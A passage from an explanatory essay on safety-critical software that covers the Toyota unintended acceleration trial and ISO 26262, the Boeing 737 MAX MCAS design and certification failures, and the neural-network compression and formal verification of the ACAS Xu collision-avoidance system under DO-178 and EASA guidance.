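Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who describes the case in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), also testified for the plaintiffs. He explained to the jury why engineers try to remove single points of failure, where one fault alone can cause an accident. By this reasoning, a design is unsafe if one memory error can disable both the throttle control and its fail-safes, even if nobody finds the particular bug, because memory errors will happen sooner or later.

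The two examinations compare as follows:

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About four months | About 18 months |
| Global variables | 9,273 | More than 11,000 |
| Violations of MISRA rules | More than 7,000, from 35 rules | More than 80,000, from the full set |
| Stack in use, before counting recursion | 41 percent, from Toyota's figures | 94 percent |
| Protection of throttle data | Multiple copies | No second copy of the throttle command |
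| Code for the monitor chip | Not supplied, according to Barr | Examined |

Any part of a program can read or change a global variable. NASA found that 82 percent of the variables in the Camry's software were global, so someone would have had to inspect the whole program to check that its tasks used them safely. The Therac-25's tasks also shared variables, with fatal results.

MISRA, a motor industry group, published its rules for the programming language C in 1998. C allows many constructions that are easy to get wrong, and the rules forbid or restrict them. Most of the violations NASA counted involved macros, which are abbreviations that a tool expands before translating the program. Breaking a rule doesn't necessarily create a bug, so even 80,000 violations wouldn't show that the throttle could open by itself.

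The stack is the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished work. If it overflows, it can overwrite other data, perhaps including the record of active tasks. Barr said Toyota reached its lower figure by leaving out about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack.

He also measured complexity by counting the independent paths through each function. In the Camry, 67 functions scored above 50, a level he called untestable, and the one that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100. Like a violation of the MISRA rules, a high score is a reason to expect mistakes but doesn't identify one.

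### Why the experts disagreed

Part of the disagreement was about facts. According to Barr, Toyota had let NASA believe that the main computer's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, when it had no such protection. NASA also didn't have the code for the monitor chip, the last defence against a runaway throttle. A Toyota engineer testified that the supplier had never given the company that code, so Toyota hadn't reviewed it either.

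The experts also applied different standards of proof. NASA reported a finding only when vehicle tests confirmed the analysis and complaints, warranty records or parts from real cars supported it. Barr had to persuade a jury that the software was more likely than not to blame. After the trial, in a post reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he claimed to have found the malfunction that NASA had looked for. He had found a mechanism and several kinds of bug that might trigger it, but he hadn't observed a bug triggering it in a car.

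NASA and Barr even judged the code's quality differently. Barr called it unreasonable. NASA found 1.41 Coverity warnings per thousand lines of code, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines, and noted that a figure near or below one usually indicates a well-managed process.

One weakness in Barr's explanation of the Bookout crash is that the monitor chip should have cut the power if Bookout had braked only after the car surged. His explanation therefore requires that she was already braking when the task died and never fully released the pedal afterwards. Barr thought this plausible because many people who pump the brakes don't release them completely. Pumping the brakes during a large throttle opening also uses up the power assistance, which may be why some drivers found the brakes so weak.

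Toyota's side is harder to reconstruct. By Barr's account, Toyota's expert said that the system had layers of protection and that the monitor chip's response to braking was a deliberate fail-safe. Barr also says that the expert left most of his criticisms unanswered, but Barr was hardly a neutral witness. The Toyota engineer testified that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that Toyota asked the court in a separate federal case to strike Barr's report, arguing that it raised a new theory too late.

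*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that the Oklahoma court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The parties then settled. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, that the verdict had rested partly on two skid marks, which he said proved that Bookout was braking. The jury may therefore have given the skid marks as much weight as the code.

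Nobody has shown that a software fault caused this or any other Toyota crash. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car removed the evidence. NASA had also noted that the car didn't record when its computer restarted. At Tyler, Fritz Hager could reproduce the Therac-25's fault, but NASA never found a Toyota in which it could reproduce the reported acceleration.

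Both teams had the access and expertise to read the main program. They disagreed about what it could do because it was too large and interconnected for anyone to follow every combination of events, even though people had written all of it and none of it was learned from data. With 24 tasks, there are more than 16 million combinations that could stop running, each in many different driving conditions.

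Everyone else had much less information. NASA's published appendix has redactions, one of which covers the number of tasks. Barr said his 800-page report was probably impossible to find outside the court system. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions.

### How ISO 26262 works

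The main standard for this kind of software in cars is ISO 26262, published in November 2011. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) describes it as an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard with four safety integrity levels. *Safe proceed*, an article about the draft of ISO 26262, reports that people in the industry considered IEC 61508 inadequate for cars with up to 100 microprocessors and wanted rules that carmakers could pass down to their suppliers.

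ISO 26262 has its own automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers score each hazard for the severity of the harm it could cause (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for drivers to avoid it (1 to 3). They then look up the level in a table in the standard, though adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

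Suppose the hazard is that a car accelerates by itself in traffic. It could kill people, and cars are often in traffic, so it might score 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid harm, the controllability score is 3 and the software has to meet ASIL D. If engineers believe that between 90 and 99 percent could, perhaps by braking, the score is 2 and ASIL C is enough. People disagreed about whether a driver could stop the Camry, and the answer would also affect how much care its developers had to take.

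For random hardware failures, the standard gives numerical targets. For software, it gives tables of methods, and it marks each as recommended or highly recommended at each level. These are some examples from the 2011 edition:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid global variables, or justify them | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
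| Avoid recursion | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Test both outcomes of every branch | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A company may use a different method if it explains why that method is good enough. It must also produce a safety case. If software of different safety levels shares a computer, the company must show that a fault in the less critical software can't disrupt the more critical software.

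These rules address several of Barr's criticisms. A company developing the Camry's throttle software to ASIL D would have had to justify using recursion and thousands of global variables. But like DO-178, the standard gives no good way to work out how much safer each method makes the software.

ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed (ISO, 2011). Later standards for automated driving try to fill this gap.

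Development of ISO 26262 began in 2006, about three years before Toyota's large recalls, according to Cadence, a company that sells chip-design software. The finished standard came out nearly two years before the Bookout verdict. The Toyota case therefore can't have been the reason for writing the standard, although the wording looks like a reply to it. The case may have encouraged companies to adopt the standard. The 2018 edition revised all ten existing parts and added two, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Revised ISO 26262 Standards Now Available from ANSI* (2019).

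US law does not appear to require ISO 26262. Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, which is undated, says that carmakers had adopted the standard quickly though no government had required it, and no later federal rule seems to have changed this. An American carmaker can therefore sell a car without showing a regulator that its software meets the standard. If someone is hurt, a court may still ask whether the company took reasonable care, and the plaintiffs' experts can compare its code with the industry's own rules, as Barr did with MISRA's rules.

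## The Boeing 737 MAX and what regulators were not told

American carmakers certify their own cars, but an aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before it can deliver a new model. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Before each crash, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

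MCAS was much simpler than the Camry's throttle software, and investigators soon understood how it had contributed to the crashes. But the FAA's specialists didn't know important details about what it could do, and most of the pilots who flew with it didn't know it existed.

### How MCAS worked

In 2011, Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing thought it didn't have time to design a new plane in response. It decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead. The 737 was designed in the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The engines on the previous version had only 17 inches of clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

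The move changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. One of the FAA's required test manoeuvres is a fast, tight turn in which the pilot pulls back on the control column. In the MAX, pilots felt the resistance slacken as they pulled, which the rules don't allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so the company turned to software. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

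MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevators are attached. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser to trim the plane, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS worked like this:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of two sensors, which sit on either side of the nose. It used one sensor on one flight and the other on the next.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
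3. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric switches on the control column, but this also reset MCAS.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle a few seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It could repeat this any number of times.
5. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches and then trim the plane by turning a wheel by hand.

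MCAS never compared the two sensors, so one stuck on a high reading had the same effect as a real approaching stall. Such faults were not rare. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on American planes.

### How its authority grew

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. It acted only when the plane was at high speed and under a high G-force, as in a tight turn. Because of the G-force condition, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have triggered it alone.

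Boeing's test pilots then found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, the MAX programme's managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speeds. A slow stall doesn't involve a high G-force, so the new version no longer required one. The limit on each movement rose to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

Boeing had already built a safer system, also called MCAS, for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation and has limited power. Pilots can switch it off by pulling back on the column.

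Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, a rating that depended on how quickly it expected pilots to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains the assumption. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow about one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in those four seconds, which a pilot should be able to correct, but would complete the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

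In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". From 2015, Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it updated six times. The House committee found that Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and that no rule specifically required it to.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three seconds it allows for reacting go back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for problems they expected. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it.

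Whether MCAS met its requirements depends on which requirements are considered. When Boeing engineers reviewed its repeated activations in June 2016, their notes recorded "no real requirement violation". The House committee disagrees, because Boeing had also written that MCAS must "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and must not interfere with recovery from a dive. MCAS clearly violated both requirements in the crashes, but "objectionable" is too vague to test. Engineers could test the detailed rules about angles and speeds, and the software followed them, but those rules did not prevent the behavior that the general requirement was meant to rule out.

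### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a MAX. The sensor read too high, and on the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, realised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain wrote down the warnings but not the stabiliser's movement or how the crew had dealt with it.

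The next morning, another crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. Neither this order nor the bulletin Boeing had issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after some had asked for more information.

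On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser but couldn't trim the plane by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Investigators agree that MCAS acted on false readings in both crashes, but they differ on how much other factors mattered. Indonesia's final report criticised the reliance on one sensor and also covered the plane's maintenance, the missing log entry and the crew's actions. The photographs that the airline had supplied as evidence of the sensor's installation showed a different plane.

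Ethiopia's final report, from December 2022, named MCAS's repeated commands as the most probable cause and attributed the false readings to an electrical fault. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is an American company, published comments objecting to parts of the report. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the crew's performance included too. It said the pilots had left the engines at high power, so the plane flew too fast for them to trim it by hand, and had used the electric switches too little. The NTSB also thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. The French bureau, BEA, agreed that the report included too little about the crew.

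The NTSB's points about the crew are reasonable but do little to defend the design. Boeing counted on pilots to correct an MCAS failure within seconds, amid several other alarms. The Lion Air crew that survived such a failure had help from a third pilot. The two captains who died each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience with the plane explains little.

### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

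Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, with no simulator time. In 2013, a group of employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to an email summarising the meeting, they worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser.

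Boeing denies hiding anything. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, referring to it by name and describing it as a new system. It also said that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but objects to how Boeing presented that information and to what Boeing left out.

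The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports part of each account. The FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments. Boeing didn't update some of the certification documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Issue papers are documents for settling how a manufacturer will deal with unusual or disputed matters. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 of them on the MAX, and none was about MCAS. According to the review, a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, leaving the pilots unable to raise the nose with the column.

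The rules for modified aircraft made the danger harder to notice. Boeing had to examine whatever it changed and whatever the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS relied on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine the unchanged parts that a new function depends on.

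On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS at a meeting scheduled for 8:00 a.m. At 11:16 a.m., the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the new version. The House committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

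Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the removal by saying that manuals should contain only what pilots need. This is partly reasonable, since nobody could learn every function of an airliner's software. But the Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. The alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed also did not work on most MAX planes, and Boeing kept delivering them despite knowing this.

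Even people at Boeing misunderstood the system. In June 2016, one engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and another replied, incorrectly, that "MCAS shuts down immediately". The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the design, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. They could have found the answers in Boeing's documents or by asking the people who had written the software.

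### Company employees as inspectors

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to do certification work through its own employees. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the company. The agency had planned to retain approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated one that December and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the plane.

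Rushby defends such arrangements on the grounds that insiders may know the system better than an outsider would, and the MAX partly supports him. An engineer who was one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked about both of the faults that mattered most in the crashes. In December 2015, the engineer asked in an email whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the plane, the engineer raised the problem of repeated activation.

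But the FAA never heard about either concern. Colleagues dismissed them, partly because they expected pilots to cope, and no rule required the engineer to report them. An authorised representative had also agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. A regulator can use an insider's knowledge only if the insider is able to pass it on and has good reason to.

The two American inquiries drew different lessons from this. The House committee attributed the FAA's failure to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It cited a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in which 43 percent of those who responded thought the agency delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate work and said the amount delegated does not in itself make planes unsafe, as long as the regulator stays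 involved. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some had little experience of the relevant technology. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

I find the second explanation more useful in practice, because the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to do all this work itself. That explanation does not excuse the pressure, though, and more staff would not have helped much if Boeing's documents still left out how MCAS had changed.

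### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, from August 2020, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never so far that the pilots can't overcome it with the column. This is close to what the tanker already had. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required its pilots to train in a simulator.

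After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review had found gaps in what Boeing told the agency about MCAS but no "noncompliances". The House committee saw the two crashes of a plane that complied with the rules as evidence that the rules needed repair. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December.

The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their airliners, including how any system works and can fail if that system can change the plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. That description closely fits MCAS. When a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing model, it must assess the effects on the whole aircraft, assume realistic pilot reaction times, and update the assessment if the design changes again. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain critical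 work. It must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf.

The FAA has been slow to turn some of this into detailed rules. The act gave it two years to write regulations on safety assessments. It updated its general rule on these assessments in August 2024, adopting changes that an advisory group had recommended in 2001 and that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged it to speed up. Earlier that year, it began requiring aircraft makers to run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks.

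Congress relaxed one provision of the act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval that month, so Congress lifted the deadline on condition that Boeing add other safeguards, including a further check on the angle of attack.

In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to do delegated work for another three years. An expert panel that the act set up had reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which made interference less likely. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay.

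Most of these measures concern what a manufacturer must tell the regulator, and none makes the code easier to read. A programmer with access to the MCAS code could have seen that the system used one sensor and could activate repeatedly. That didn't help an FAA specialist working from outdated documents or a pilot whose manual didn't mention MCAS.

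## Neural networks in aircraft

Reading the code of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions, reveals much less about its behaviour than reading that of MCAS would have. The program mostly looks up computer-calculated numbers in an enormous table.

Large airliners carry TCAS, a collision warning system with rules written by people. ACAS X, its intended successor, is somewhere between conventional software and a learned component. Researchers have also turned one version of ACAS X into neural networks and tried to prove that those networks behave properly.

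### How ACAS X gets its advice

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of the drone version, ACAS Xu, that gives horizontal advice. It can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict, or advise a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven variables, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

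The developers made the table with dynamic programming, a method of finding the best decision at each step of a process that is partly random:

1. They divided each of the seven quantities into steps, which gave a grid of millions of possible situations.
2. They estimated how likely each situation was to lead to each of the others a moment later, depending on the advice.
3. They set penalties, with a severe one for a near-collision and milder ones for unnecessary alerts.
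4. A computer then gave every piece of advice in every situation a score, which combined the immediate penalty with the penalties likely to follow.

In symbols, the score for advice a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the best score available in that situation. In flight, the system finds the nearest situation in the grid and picks the advice with the highest score. Because sensors are imprecise, it does this for several likely situations and weights the results.

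So people chose the penalties and probabilities, and the scores were calculated from them. Each score still has a definite meaning, because it is the total penalty to expect if the developers' assumptions are right, and an engineer can repeat the calculation. Predicting from the penalties how the whole table will behave is much harder. In simulations, Julian and colleagues found that one version too often signalled that an encounter was over and then had to advise another turn, so the scores had to change.

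The table's developers relied heavily on simulation to show that it was safe, running it through about 1.5 million encounters. In 2014 they also tested ACAS Xu in flight on a NASA drone. Other researchers analysed an ACAS X table mathematically, looking for regions where following its advice could not lead to a collision. RTCA, which publishes DO-178, issued a standard for the airliner version in 2018 and one for the drone version in 2020. The standards come with the tables, so experts can examine one set of numbers on behalf of every manufacturer.

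### Fitting the table into 45 networks

The full drone table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers shrank it by a factor of 180, but it still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version small enough for old ones, under about 120 megabytes.

They tried simpler methods first. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula, was hardly better than guessing the average score every time. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 weights differed in only 2 percent and took up 2.4 megabytes.

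The 2 percent figure depended on a change to the training. Training normally reduces the average error in the scores, but the two best options often have almost equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. The researchers therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best option look worse or another option look better. When the table advised a turn, a network trained the ordinary way gave the same advice only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The new method raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. The overall error rate is lower than these figures suggest because the table advises no turn in most situations.

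The network was also 50 times slower than the table. The researchers solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lost vertical separation. Only one of them has to run at a time. They then simulated 10 million encounters:

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters in which the advice changed direction |
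|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 57% | 4.8% |
| After the first correction | 1.56 | 61% | 4.4% |
| After the second correction | 1.45 | 65% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had about 25 percent more near-collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues traced this to two problems. The table contained a penalty that applied abruptly when two aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks of this kind produce smooth functions, so they represented the abrupt change badly, and trying to fit it also made their scores worse elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with a few lines of ordinary code.

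The second problem was harder to notice. ACAS Xu is designed to adjust the scores during flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The new training method had widened the gap between the best option's score and the rest, so these adjustments often no longer changed the advice. Comparing the networks directly with the table would not have revealed this, because the two matched well before the adjustments.

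Julian and colleagues say that the final networks beat the table on every measure except changes of direction. That claim is generous for near-collisions. If all the encounters counted equally, the networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the networks did roughly as well as the table in a thousandth of the space.

A neural network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the lookup table as a diagram of yes-or-no questions, which would avoid training.

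### What Reluplex proved

Even ten million simulated encounters leave some situations untested, and a network might do something odd in one of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to check every input in a region at once. The researchers tried it on an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal nodes.

Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. This function is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once someone knows which nodes are on (passing on a positive number) and which are off, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether any input gives a particular output.

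A simple network might have one input, x, and two nodes. The first node calculates the ReLU of x, the second calculates the ReLU of −x, and the network outputs their sum. An engineer might want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or positive, the second node outputs 0 and the network outputs x. If x is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the network outputs −x. Neither x nor −x can exceed 1 in this range, so checking these two cases proves the property for infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time could not do.

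300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first ignores some of the on-or-off rules and looks for an input that would violate the property, then repairs any node whose numbers break its rule. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off, only after a node has needed five repairs. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the rest often had only one possible state. If it rules out every case without finding a violation, the property holds.

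Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one. In these networks, the lowest score indicates the best advice.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
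| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two kinds of encounter, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
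| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

This adds up to about ten days of computing. Reluplex answered eight easier questions in seconds or minutes, while the best general-purpose tool answered only three of them with a limit of four hours per question.

The researchers responded differently to the two false properties. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But retraining changes the weights, so someone would have to prove the network's other properties again. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. They may well have been right, but a manufacturer under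 pressure could use the same reasoning to excuse a real fault.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could alter the advice. They chose five input points for one network and tried five sizes of change at each. At three of the points, they proved that even the largest size of change could not alter the advice, although one proof took four hours. At the other two, some of the larger changes altered it.

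Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic to save time, so its results are not strictly guaranteed, although the researchers took steps to keep the errors small. The properties it checked also concern only single pieces of advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move, which the researchers left for later.

### What verification can handle now

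Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest that still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Entrants had 116 seconds to answer each of 186 questions about these networks.

Other networks in the contest are far larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 weights and other adjustable numbers. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. Including a network in the contest doesn't mean anyone can fully verify it, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. Some networks are also simplified. The contest's vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of their test images correctly.

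The property the tools have to prove matters at least as much as the size of the network. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "directly ahead" with numbers. No formula defines which combinations of pixels in a camera image show a glider. For image networks, engineers therefore usually try to prove that small changes to one particular picture won't change the answer, which doesn't establish how the network will handle a new picture.

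One benchmark in the contest tries to get around this with a second network that generates images. It takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The tool has to prove that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for a range of these images. This gives the pixels a physical meaning, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

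The tools can also contain bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes questions designed to catch tools that claim false proofs. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, is largely the work of a language model. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Before trusting a proof from such a tool, a regulator would probably need a separate program to check it.

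### What breaks in DO-178

DO-178 requires developers to trace code to requirements. They can do this for the code that runs a neural network, but not for the network's weights. For example, a system might be required never to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. All the weights together determine whether the system meets this requirement, and no particular weight implements it.

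Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network goes through the nodes one by one, multiplies and adds, replaces any negative total with zero, and then picks the lowest of five scores. It has few decisions, and each depends on a single condition. The main one is whether a total is negative. One encounter uses all 300 nodes, and some totals will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so a single test exercises both outcomes of that decision. A few more tests would achieve full MC/DC, the strictest kind of coverage in DO-178.

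Those tests would provide almost no information about the advice. An engineer could replace every weight with a random number, and the same kind of tests would still cover the whole program. Covering the program for a network with 138 million weights might not take many more tests.

The other benefits Rushby saw in MC/DC also disappear. Developers can reach full coverage with one vague requirement, and harmful behavior the network learned in training leaves no coverage gap for a reviewer to find.

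Measuring coverage of the nodes instead would also take only a few tests if, for example, each node had to be on in one test and off in another. Covering every combination of nodes is impossible. Conventional programs also have more combinations of branches than anyone can test, but their individual branches, unlike a network's nodes, usually correspond to something in the requirements, such as weight on the landing gear.

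The ACAS X table has some of the same problems, because the program that looks up a score is also easy to cover fully with tests. DO-178C requires developers to show that data like the table's scores are correct and complete. An engineer can check a score by recalculating it, but a neural network's weights have no correct values to check them against, since another training run would produce different weights that might work just as well.

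Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* concludes that regulators will have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software. European regulators have worked out how to do that in some detail.

### EASA's W-shaped process

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes what EASA calls learning assurance. The report, which isn't binding, comes from a joint project in 2020 and 2021 between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera system to detect other aircraft. Daedalean thus helped design the process by which regulators might judge its own product, which is a little uncomfortable, although few others had the necessary experience.

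Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle for the data and training, and so makes a W:

1. Engineers write requirements for the system and for its learned component.
2. They collect and label data that match those requirements.
3. Before training, they decide how to measure performance and which types of network to try.
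4. They train the candidates, compare them and choose one.
5. They test the chosen network on data they have kept separate.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.
7. They check that the converted network still performs as well and doesn't need too much time or memory.
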